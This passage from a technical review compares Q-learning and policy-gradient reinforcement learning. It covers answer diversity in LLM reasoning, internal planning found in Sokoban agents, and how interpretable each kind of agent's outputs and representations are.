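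*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) sorts the existing remedies into entropy terms that discourage narrow distributions, objectives that reward Pass@k directly, and changes to the data or training procedure. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another option, a bonus for rare final answers.

Gai and colleagues found that an entropy bonus improved results on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, but made them worse on a set of maths problems. An entropy penalty had the opposite effects. Countdown puzzles often have many solutions, so variety is worth some loss of accuracy there. Gai and colleagues' own method rewards less common answers only if they are correct, and it improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k on every dataset they tested.

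*Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) encourages variety by adding a reward to GRPO for lines of reasoning that begin differently. It compares only their opening words, because differences in length can make whole answers look more varied than they are. If the reward is too strong, the model may produce superficially different reasoning at the expense of correct answers.

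All these remedies keep the policy-gradient rule. If they work well enough, a developer who wants varied answers has less reason to switch to Q-learning.

### Value-based training at a larger scale

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the closest large-scale counterpart to the path-finding study. It tests a method called ROVER on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. ROVER uses the same outcome reward as PPO and GRPO, so the study avoids the main weakness of the comparison by Wang and colleagues.

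ROVER is based on the Q-values of a policy that picks every later token at random. Such a policy would almost never solve a maths problem, but its Q-value for a token is above zero whenever at least one correct answer can still be reached after that token. He et al. prove that always picking the token with the highest Q-value is optimal if each sequence of tokens can be reached in only one way and the reward, given at the end, is either 0 or a fixed positive amount. To keep several solutions, they sample from a softmax over the Q-values instead.

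They illustrate this with a task of choosing three letters from A to D, in which four sequences earn a reward. Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration settled on one of the four, while ROVER found them all and, according to He and colleagues, succeeded every time at a temperature of 1. Exact Q-values for a random policy would give a success rate of only about 14 per cent at that temperature. After any first letter, the correct second letter has a Q-value of 0.25 and the other three have 0, so the softmax gives the correct one a probability of 30 per cent. The correct third letter then has a probability of 48 per cent. The perfect score must therefore depend on some other detail of the implementation.

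On language models, ROVER is also closer to a policy gradient than its description suggests. It defines a token's Q-value as the temperature times the log of the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at the start of the round. It trains this Q-value towards the answer's reward, minus the group's average reward, plus the average Q-value at the next step. At the start of a round every log-ratio is zero, so the first update is exactly a REINFORCE update with the group average as its baseline. The methods diverge only as the model changes, because ROVER stops raising a token's probability once its Q-value reaches the target, while plain REINFORCE would continue.

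The results are still strong. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 39.7 for GRPO and 41.1 for DAPO, the best policy-gradient method. Its Pass@256 on three sets of competition problems was 16.8 percentage points higher than that of the best other method. The 4-billion-parameter model beat GRPO by only 1.2 points in average accuracy. A language model that judged correct answers found 6.8 per cent more distinct strategies in the 8-billion-parameter model's answers than in GRPO's, a much smaller difference than in Pass@256.

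Using Q-values can reduce diversity too. *Q-Steer* (2026) used learned action values to steer models that design molecules. The average reward rose, but the share of unique molecules fell with every training method and both types of network, most of all with PPO, where it fell by 0.21. In the path-finding task, all correct moves had equal Q-values, so favouring high values spread the choices between them. If some good options have higher Q-values than others, favouring high values concentrates the choices on the higher-valued options.

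### A fair test at scale

A better test would be to train copies of one pretrained model with each combination of learning rule and reward type, including the one missing from the table above. Countdown would be a suitable task because a program can check each arithmetic step, determine whether the target is still reachable, and list every solution. The policy-gradient models would need a baseline, and all the models would need the same amount of computation and similar exploration. Training should continue well after accuracy stops improving, because the policy-gradient model in the path-finding study lost its remaining diversity during that period.

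The researchers would then sample from every model at many temperatures on unseen puzzles and count the different correct solutions at equal accuracy. If the policy gradient with process reward kept as many solutions as the Q-learner, the reward would explain most of Wang and colleagues' result. If the Q-learner kept more with both rewards, the learning rule would be the better explanation.

The pretrained model produces some correct solutions only rarely. The most specific prediction is that Q-learning should make these about as likely as the common correct ones if its forecasts are accurate, while a policy gradient should leave them rare or eliminate them. Including puzzles with longer solutions would show whether the forecasts stay accurate enough for this as the number of decisions grows.

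## Planning inside networks that were never given a planner

In Wang and colleagues' analysis of path-finding, a small transformer could follow a valid path to the end by working out only the next move at each step. Some other networks work out a whole route before acting, although nobody built a planner into them. The best-studied example was trained with a policy-gradient method, which raises the question of whether Q-learning would have produced the same ability.

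### Three meanings of planning

Explicit search uses a model of the environment, which predicts the state that will follow an action. In the two-state task, an agent with such a model could simulate "right, up", get a return of 2.7, compare it with the return of 1 for "left", and go right. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that this kind of model is not mysterious, because the designers decide where it is and how it learns.

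A trained Q-learner doesn't have to search ahead to state B before it moves, because its forecast of 2.7 for "right" already includes the reward for going up later. A trained policy network stores only the resulting choice, so it doesn't have to search either.

Internal planning is computation in which a network forms a future course of action and revises it before the agent acts. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for it in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent must form possible sequences of future actions, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and these sequences must influence how it acts. The agent doesn't need an explicit model of the environment.

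Neither learning rule requires internal planning. In the two-state task, either rule needs only a table of four numbers. But stored answers are not enough when the agent keeps meeting new situations.

Sokoban is a puzzle game often used to test planning. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Since the player can't pull a box, one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Suppose one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box is further inside. In Bush and colleagues' version, pushing the first box onto its target immediately earns 1 point but blocks the corridor, which forfeits the 10 points for finishing. If the agent could finish in 20 steps by first moving the box aside, those 10 points would be worth 10 × 0.97²⁰ ≈ 5.4 at their discount factor of 0.97.

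A Q-network should therefore assign a higher value to moving the box aside than to the tempting push, and a policy network should give moving it aside a higher probability. In an unfamiliar level, both networks have to infer from the layout that the tempting push is a mistake. Q-learning and policy-gradient training can both favour internal planning, provided the network has enough computation for it.

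### A network that plans in Sokoban

Most of the evidence comes from a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Each layer's memory holds a set of numbers for each square of the board, and the layer updates each square's numbers using those of neighbouring squares. The main version has three layers and runs them for three passes, called ticks, before every move. The network has no explicit model of the game and no search procedure.

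Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on 900,000 levels for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels. They used IMPALA, an actor-critic method in the policy-gradient family. The policy and the critic shared nearly the whole network, so the same layers were trained to predict reward and to choose moves.

The researchers looked for plans using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Both could also predict "never". A probe for a single square used only the 32 memory values that one layer held for that square.

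The table gives scores for probes of the second layer and for probes given only the board. Each score is an average over the five possible answers, so that the very common answer "never" doesn't dominate. A perfect score is 1.

| What the probe saw | Box pushes | Agent's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Network's memory, one square | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Network's memory, 3 × 3 squares | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Board, one square | 0.25 | 0.23 |
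| Board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Probes that read the network's memory did little better when they were also given the neighbouring squares, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at that square's own location. Together, the decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes that predicted the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead did much worse. The network's plan is therefore more like a map of directions than a list of moves.

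A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan and watched what the agent did. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. By default, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

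With this change to the third layer, the agent took the long way round in 98.8 per cent of attempts and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts respectively. The box result is clearer evidence because the success rate in the walking levels varied greatly between random patterns.

Extra computation improved the plans. When the researchers held the agent still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 more ticks, the decoded plan predicted its later actions better. On 200 levels with a corridor trap like the one above, the agent solved none without the extra time and the vast majority with it. Adding the right arrows to its memory could have the same effect. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time in the same period that the probes began to find plans.

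Bush and colleagues liken the process to parallel bidirectional search because several decoded routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Searching from both ends can save a lot of work. With three options at every step, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten moves, but only 2 × 3⁵ = 486 sequences of five moves from the two ends combined. In some levels the network first drew an impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one or sent the box to a different target. The evidence for these changes consisted of examples, which did not show how the network produced them.

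### Reading the algorithm from the weights

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC of the same design, also with IMPALA. Their probe for box pushes correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the plan was less reliable on standard hard levels than on Bush and colleagues' handmade ones. It redirected a box as intended 49 per cent of the time, or 82.5 per cent counting any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level.

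The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses points for every step. Its plans are worse than usual when it starts circling and improve about 60 per cent faster while it circles. Making it stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned in training to delay irreversible moves until its plan was better.

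Taufeeque and colleagues doubted, with low confidence, that the network searches by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They couldn't find a value for each plan in the activations. The extra time the network needed to solve a level also didn't track how much work the level took for A*, a standard search algorithm.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, found that 59 of the 96 channels in the network's memory carry the plan. Each channel holds one number per square. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

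The weights between these channels build a plan as follows:

1. Routes start at the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Each route grows square by square, preferably in a straight line, and turns when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two routes conflict on a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

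This supports the description of the process as bidirectional search and shows that competing routes coexist for a while. The weights also contain part of a model of the game, since they encode which square a box reaches when the agent pushes it. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

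Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations in these channels to Q-values, because positive values spread from targets, negative values spread from obstacles, and the stronger value overrides the weaker one. Unlike real Q-values, the activations don't reflect route length. A longer route should have a lower value, because the agent loses 0.1 points per step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. Policy-gradient training with a critic produced something that partly works like a map of Q-values, without any Q-learning update. The researchers call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and note that its internal values differ harmlessly from the training reward.

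AI research agents have since repeated much of the original study. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave groups of these agents a trained Sokoban agent and the research question, but no web access. The groups recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, but missed the bidirectional planning. This is only a weak independent check, because Chung was also an author of the original study and the language models behind the agents may have been trained on that paper. Other AI systems given the same task recovered at most about a fifth of the findings, partly because they probed for unsuitable things.

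There appears to be no comparable study of a Q-learning agent, and none that trains the same network with both rules and then looks for internal planning. The shared critic makes it harder to infer what such studies would find. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably estimates reward by counting active squares in the plan. If learning to forecast reward helped the plan develop, a Q-learner might well develop one too, since forecasting reward is all it learns to do. But if the plan developed because the policy needed it to choose moves, the critic may simply have used what was already there.

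### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero have a built-in planner, Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead using a policy to propose moves and a value function to score positions. AlphaZero searches with the known rules of the game, while MuZero searches with a model it has learned.

Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B a probability of 0.2. The search has tried A eight times, with an average score of 0.1, and B once, with a score of 0.3. It next tries the move with the highest value of

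average score + c × policy probability × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this move)

where c controls how much the search explores. With c at 1, A gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 3/9 ≈ 0.37 and B gets 0.3 + 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.6, so the search tries B again. It follows B to a position it hasn't yet scored, and the value function gives that position, say, 0.7. B's average rises from 0.3 to 0.5, which makes the search more likely to return to it.

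After 100 tries, the search might have chosen B 70 times. The agent would then probably play B, and training would move the policy's probability for B from 0.2 towards 0.7. In a board game, training also moves the value function towards the final result. Better proposals and scores improve the next search, which then provides better moves to learn from. The policy learns by imitating the search instead of following a REINFORCE update, and the value function learns without Q-learning's maximum over forecasts, so neither rule fully describes these systems.

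Explicit search has advantages and drawbacks. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that seeing an agent's plans made its future actions much easier to predict if the agent used explicit search. But according to *Thinker* (2023), tree search needed 2,000 simulations to play Sokoban well. Bush and colleagues also cite a comparison in which DRC agents outperformed MuZero, which uses tree search, at the game.

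A network trained alongside a search can also learn to look ahead by itself. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a study of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. The researchers found that its network contained information about the best moves up to three ply (a ply is one player's turn) ahead. Internal look-ahead has appeared both in a network that learned mainly from search results and in one trained with an actor-critic method.

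### Language models

Evidence of internal planning in language models is more mixed. The usual method is to train a probe to predict a later token from the model's current activations. According to the same survey, one probe could predict tokens four positions ahead in GPT-2, but only from some layers. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested three models on general text and found that by eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from token frequency. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used text from an artificial grammar and got inconclusive results beyond the next token.

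These negative results don't rule out planning. The DRC would also have looked like a poor planner if Bush and colleagues had probed only for its action a fixed number of steps ahead. Similarly, a language model might represent the point of a paragraph before it represents the wording, and a probe for exact tokens would miss this.

Rhyming verse is a better test because the last word of a line limits what can come before it. *ParaScopes* (2025) describes a study of planning in poems as some of the strongest evidence that language models plan. That study traced the model's internal circuits and found that candidate rhyme words were active before the model began the line. *Where's the Plan?* treats planning as specific to certain tasks, and used general text as a case where no planning was expected.

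None of this evidence distinguishes the effects of the two learning rules. A language model may learn to prepare for later words by predicting text, before any reinforcement learning. *ParaScopes* cites a finding that training on human feedback changes how models represent future text, but comparing a model before and after such training doesn't show what Q-learning would have done. Reasoning models can also write and revise a plan in text, which gives them extra computation before an answer, much as standing still does for the DRC.

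### The importance of memory, computation and the task

The design of the network clearly affects how well an agent does on tasks that need planning. Guez and colleagues compared several general-purpose designs on Sokoban:

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
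| Recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory | 5% | 74% |

The last row shows that memory isn't enough. The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, and the rules of Sokoban are local, so the network can extend a route one square at a time. I2A and VIN, two designs with built-in planning structures, solved only 84 and 56 per cent of levels.

Bush and colleagues also found signs of internal planning in other networks. These included a DRC with one layer and nine ticks, which solved 84.9 per cent of levels, and a DRC with nine layers and one tick, which solved 94.2 per cent. A ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory between moves seemed to refine its plan from layer to layer. Several steps of computation before each move may therefore matter more than memory, which only lets a plan carry over from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of planning in a simplified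 Pac-Man, another grid game, but consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Internal planning may well depend more on the network, the computation and the task than on the learning rule. But the Sokoban studies can't establish this, because researchers decoded plans only from agents trained with actor-critic methods.

Training the DRC in three ways could settle the question for Sokoban. One copy would keep the shared critic, another would have its critic in a separate network, and a third would learn by Q-learning, with one output per move. Researchers would train each with one tick and with three, using several random seeds. They would then compare copies that solve the same share of levels by applying Bush and colleagues' probes, altering the plan as Bush and colleagues did, and giving the copies extra time before acting.

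If the Q-learner played equally well but had no decodable routes and gained nothing from extra time, the learning rule would matter for internal planning. If only the copy with the separate critic lacked these signs of planning, forecasting reward would be the likely cause of the plans. If removing two ticks changed the results more than changing the learning rule did, computation would matter more than the rule. The Q-learner would have a reasonable chance of playing well enough for the comparison, because the median solution to an ordinary training level takes 30 steps, and Park expects Q-learning to struggle at around 100 decisions.

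## What can be read from each kind of agent

Researchers needed probes to find the plans inside the Sokoban networks, but anyone who runs an agent can read its outputs. A Q-network outputs the predicted return for each action, so an observer can see how much higher the prediction is for the chosen action than for the others, and can compare it with what happens next. A policy network outputs only the probability of each action.

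### The same probabilities for different stakes

Suppose a delivery robot has to make two decisions. In a hallway, the shorter corridor leads to a return of 10 and a slightly longer one to 9.9. At the top of a staircase, turning away leads to a return of 10 and driving on leads to 0. Well-trained agents of the two kinds might give these outputs:

| Decision | Q-network's forecasts | Policy's probabilities |
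|---|---|---|
| Shorter or longer corridor | 10 and 9.9 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| Turn away from the stairs or drive on | 10 and 0 | 0.99 and 0.01 |

A supervisor can see from the Q-network's outputs that a wrong choice lowers the expected return by 0.1 in the hallway and by 10 at the stairs. The policy's probabilities are the same in both places, so the supervisor can't use them to tell which decision matters more.

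Early in training, the probabilities carry some information about the stakes. If the robot starts with equal probabilities and a step size of 0.1, and every REINFORCE update equals its average, the probability of the better action at the stairs reaches 0.99 after about 50 updates. The probability of taking the shorter corridor is only 0.56 by then, and takes about 5,400 updates to reach 0.99. But someone who sees only the finished policy can't tell whether a probability of 0.99 comes from a large difference in return or from long training on a small one.

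After full training with a KL penalty, an observer who knows the penalty's strength, β, and the reference policy can recover the gaps between Q-values but not the Q-values themselves, as the comparison of logits and Q-values showed. The same probabilities imply larger gaps when the penalty is stronger. If the reference policy gives two actions equal probability and the trained policy gives them 0.73 and 0.27, the gap between their Q-values is about 1 when β is 1 and about 10 when β is 10.

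The Q-network's forecast can also be wrong. It is too high, for example, if it puts the return for turning away from the stairs at 10 and the robot then collects 6 on average. A policy network's probability of 0.99 for the same action correctly describes the robot's behaviour, whatever return follows.

This check has two complications. Q-learning's forecasts don't account for future exploration, so a robot that still explores may collect less reward than forecast, even when the forecast is accurate. Ordinary operation also tests only the forecasts for actions the robot takes. Checking the forecast of 0 for driving on would require sending a robot down the stairs, preferably in simulation.

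### How accurate the forecasts are

Q-learning tends to overestimate returns, which adds to the build-up of errors in long tasks. The overestimate grows with the number of actions. Suppose every action in a state has the same true value and each forecast has an independent random error, spread evenly between −1 and 1. With m actions, the highest forecast is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

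Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, compared DQN's forecasts on six Atari games with the returns that its trained policies collected. The forecasts were consistently too high. In two games they were far too high, and the agent's score fell when the overestimation began.

Errors in the forecasts change the agent's choice only if they change the order of the forecasts. In the two-state task, forecasts of 1.5 for "left" and 8 for "right" are in the right order, so the agent behaves perfectly, but an observer who trusts the gap of 6.5 will think the decision matters far more than it does. If the forecast for "right" is correct but the forecast for "left" is 3 instead of 1, the agent makes the wrong choice. Good behaviour is therefore evidence that the forecasts are in the right order, but only weak evidence about their size.

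Van Hasselt and colleagues reduced the overestimation of action values with Double DQN. The current network picks the best next action, and the target network, an older copy of it, forecasts that action's value. An error in one network is then less likely to inflate the training target, but the two networks still share many errors because they share much of their history.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that these shared errors still matter. They ran test episodes on 57 Atari games and averaged the difference between each forecast and the return that followed it. On average, Double DQN's forecasts were too high in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Their method trains two Q-functions, each evaluating the other's choice of next action. It reduced overestimation in 42 of the games and outperformed Double DQN in 47.

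Making the two Q-functions more independent lowered the forecasts further but didn't improve play. When the two shared their hidden layers, the typical score was 31 per cent above Double DQN's. With completely separate networks, it was 23 per cent above, and the forecasts were often too low. Also giving each network its own replay memory lowered the forecasts again and made play much worse. A developer who wants the highest score may therefore not choose the agent with the most accurate forecasts.

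Individual forecasts can be unreliable even when the average error is near zero, because a forecast that is 5 too high in one state cancels one that is 5 too low in another. Someone who wants to use forecasts to spot danger has to check them in dangerous situations, which are often rare in the data.

### Forecasts without reasons

Even an exact forecast doesn't show what the agent expects to happen. "Right" has a Q-value of 2.7 in the two-state task because it leads to a reward of 3 one step later. It would have the same Q-value if it gave a reward of 2.7 at once and ended the episode.

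In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), Yau, Russell and Hadfield prove that no method can in general recover the expected future from Q-values after training. In their example, an agent makes two moves. Both first moves give no reward, and each leads to a state where the second move earns either 2 or 1. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so the value of the starting state doesn't show which route the agent will take.

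Their remedy is to record the missing information during training in what they call a belief map. For each action in each state, the map stores how often the agent can expect to visit every later state and action, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning updates a forecast, the same rule updates the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

Here H(s, a) is the map for action a in state s, 1(s, a) adds one visit to that pair, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. In the two-state task, the map for "right" in A settles at 1 for going right in A and 0.9 for going up in B. Multiplying each number by its reward and adding the results gives the Q-value, 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The map shows that this Q-value comes entirely from going up in B.

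For look-up tables that start at zero, the map and the Q-values agree in this way after every update, as long as the reward depends only on the state and action. This agreement isn't guaranteed for neural networks, but Yau and colleagues found that the method still worked in practice.

A simpler alternative is to run the trained agent in a simulator and watch what it does. This shows its behaviour but may not show what its forecasts are based on. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of stored hands, and it stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map gave too much weight to going bust (exceeding 21 and losing), which explained its caution. A simulation with a properly shuffled deck would not have revealed that expectation.

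### Forecasts from a critic

A policy-gradient agent with a critic also has some forecasts, such as the 2.7 for A and 3 for B in the two-state task. An observer who knows the rules can combine these with the rewards to get a value for each action, which gives 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for "right" and 1 for "left". An observer who doesn't know where each action leads gets a forecast only for the state.

The policy doesn't use these forecasts to choose actions. If someone replaces the critic's output for A with −100 after training, the agent still goes right. But replacing a Q-network's output for "right" with −100 makes the agent go left.

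*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) makes a related distinction between an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes, and treats each as needing its own explanation. Suppose an analysis finds that a low battery reading lowers the critic's forecast for the delivery robot. This explains the prediction but not the behaviour, because the policy might ignore the battery reading. Finding out would require changing the reading and seeing whether the robot acts differently.

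Models trained with GRPO have no critic to examine, and developers don't need to keep PPO's critic after training.

### Training a model that is readable by design

Another approach is to replace the neural network with a model people can follow. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a speed is above some threshold, to choose an action. Ordinary trees can't learn by gradient descent, because a small change in a threshold usually has no effect on the action and occasionally switches it to a different one. A differentiable decision tree replaces each yes or no with a weight that varies smoothly between 0 and 1, and researchers convert it into an ordinary tree after training.

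Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, asked which learning rule suits such trees better. They tested this on a task with four states in a row, numbered 1 to 4. The agent starts in state 2 or 3 and earns a reward for each step it spends in either, but the episode ends if it reaches state 1 or 4. It should therefore go right from state 2 and left from state 3.

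One question is enough for this task: is the state number above 2.5? If so, go left, and otherwise go right. In the differentiable version, the weight on "yes" in state s is

1 / (1 + exp( −k(s − φ) ))

where φ is the threshold and k sets how sharply the answer changes. With φ at 2.5 and k at 1, state 3 gets a weight of 0.62 on "yes" and state 2 gets 0.38. For Q-learning, each end of the tree holds a forecast for each action. For a policy gradient, it holds the actions' probabilities.

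Silva and colleagues set the ends of the tree to suitable values in advance and calculated where each learning rule would move the threshold. The Q-learning update was zero at five thresholds, only one of them 2.5. The policy-gradient update was zero at a single threshold, about 2.465 for episodes that start in state 2 and 2.535 for those that start in state 3. Both of these policy-gradient thresholds give the right tree after conversion, because any threshold between 2 and 3 separates the two middle states.

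Silva's *Learning Differentiable Decision Trees for Reinforcement Learning* describes the other four thresholds as poor solutions at which Q-learning would stop. That probably overstates the danger. When an update depends on a single number, the points where the update is zero usually alternate between attracting and repelling the threshold, so some of the four are unlikely to trap it. The policy gradient still did better because it had no wrong stopping points. Q-learning probably has them because it adjusts the threshold to make its forecasts more accurate, and errors from different steps of an episode can cancel at a threshold that leads to poor choices.

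This calculation covered one small task with a favourable starting point. Silva and colleagues then used PPO for all their larger experiments, so they did not show that Q-learning produces worse trees in practice. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better. The last column is for ordinary trees fitted to the best agent's recorded choices.

| Task | Differentiable tree | Same tree after conversion | Neural network | Tree fitted to recorded choices |
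|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 66.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 | −280.9 |
| Tracking wildfires | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 | −67.9 |
| Small StarCraft II battles | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 | −3.0 |

Converting the differentiable tree into a readable one barely reduced performance in the first task but ruined it in the landing task. A differentiable tree can mix several answers and combine several measurements in one question, whereas the readable version must use one measurement per question and choose one answer. In a study, 15 participants found the converted trees easier to use than a simplified neural network and predicted the agent's actions more quickly with them.

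A method called VIPER produces readable decision trees from Q-learning by training a tree to imitate an agent that has already learned. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that VIPER works well in most environments but needs a good Q-learning agent as its teacher, which isn't always available. The better learning rule may therefore depend on whether the tree learns from reward or from another agent.

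A readable policy tree shows exactly when the robot turns away from the stairs, but like any other policy, it doesn't show how much worse it would be to drive on.

### What DQN and PPO represent

The two learning rules produce different outputs, but this doesn't show whether their hidden layers also differ. Each layer turns the input into a list of activations, and later layers process two states with similar lists in nearly the same way. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), an early study of DQN, found that the network's features grouped game states in a hierarchy, and used these groups to describe its policies in three Atari games. But the study didn't include a policy-gradient agent for comparison.

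In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained DQN and PPO on the same maze, using networks that matched in every layer up to the output. They then compared which states each network represented as similar.

They considered two ways in which states can be alike. In a grid of four squares with the goal in the top right corner, the agent can reach the goal by moving up from the bottom right square or right from the top left square. If we reflect the grid across the diagonal through the goal, and swap "up" with "right" and "down" with "left", these two squares change places and every move still has the same result and the same reward. The two squares are therefore equivalent, and a solution for one also gives a solution for the other. A mapping of this kind is called an MDP homomorphism, and here it reduces the four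 squares to three distinct situations.

States can also be alike because they share a best action. Moving up is a best move from both the bottom left and bottom right squares, although the first is two moves from the goal and the second is one. But the two equivalent squares have different best moves.

The maze came from an experiment on mice and had six forks between the start and the goal. Both agents received an overhead image of it as input. Their networks had two convolutional layers followed by two layers of 128 units. After these layers, DQN had one output per move, while PPO had a policy and a critic. The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other reward.

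After both agents could solve the maze consistently, Halvagal and colleagues recorded each layer's activations for every state and subtracted the average. They calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of states, which is 1 if two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In DQN, equivalent states had high similarity, while states that shared a best action had low similarity. PPO showed the reverse. Its critic shared the hidden layers with the policy but predicted returns less accurately than DQN did, which suggests that the policy's updates influenced those layers more than the critic's did.

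Each network showed its characteristic pattern before its performance peaked, so the networks were organised differently while they were still learning to solve the maze.

### Could something else explain the difference?

PPO's grouping of states by action can't be a side effect of grouping equivalent states, because only 5 per cent of the pairs of states that shared a best action were equivalent. Equivalent pairs made up 2.4 per cent of all pairs, and 62 per cent of them shared a best action. Among all pairs, 30 per cent did.

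The same figures show that PPO's grouping must depend on more than the best action. If PPO gave every pair with a shared best action a similarity of 0.5 and every other pair 0, equivalent pairs would average 0.31, about twice the overall average of 0.15, because so many of them share a best action. But PPO's similarity for equivalent pairs stayed near the overall average. PPO may mostly group neighbouring squares in the same corridor, which look alike and have the same best move, while equivalent squares lie in different branches of the maze.

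A similar doubt applies to DQN. Equivalent states always have the same value, and Halvagal and colleagues note that in this maze the pattern of values coincides with the pattern of equivalence. DQN may therefore have learned how far each state is from the goal without learning that different branches have the same structure. Comparing states that have equal values but aren't equivalent would help show whether DQN learned the shared structure or only the distances.

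DQN and PPO also collect and reuse data differently, so Halvagal and colleagues added a neural-network version of Sarsa, which is value-based like DQN but on-policy like PPO. They trained Sarsa and retrained the other two agents on a smaller maze with four levels of forks, and Sarsa grouped states as DQN did. This is good evidence that the learning objective matters more than how the agent collects its data. The control isn't perfect, because Sarsa received an added reward for getting closer to the goal, which changes the values it has to predict.

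Two other tests used tasks without an exact list of equivalent states, so mirror images served as a substitute. In one of them, Cartpole, an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Both networks gave high similarity to states in which the agent chose the same action, so they no longer differed in this respect. Only DQN gave mirrored states a higher similarity than random pairs.

In the video game Pong, DQN's similarity for mirrored states was only slightly above the baseline. PPO grouped states by action only near the end of the network, most strongly in the part that produced the policy. Any policy network has to separate actions at that point, so the Pong result is weaker evidence about the earlier layers. The strongest evidence comes from the maze, and how far the contrast extends to larger tasks is not yet known.

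### Does the difference help with new tasks?

Halvagal and colleagues expected DQN's representations to be more useful in a new game, because a reflection can have the same meaning in two games while an action may not. They trained agents on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and then trained them on another of the three games for 20 million steps. They used three random seeds for each combination. The table shows average rewards over the last 200 episodes, first for agents trained only on the second game and then for those with earlier training.

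| First game | Second game | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

Earlier training helped DQN in five of six cases and PPO in one. But four of DQN's five gains were smaller than the standard deviation of its scores without earlier training, and its largest change was a loss, from Space Invaders to Pong. Halvagal and colleagues point out that the direction of the symmetry changes between those two games. It also changes from Breakout to Pong, where DQN improved slightly.

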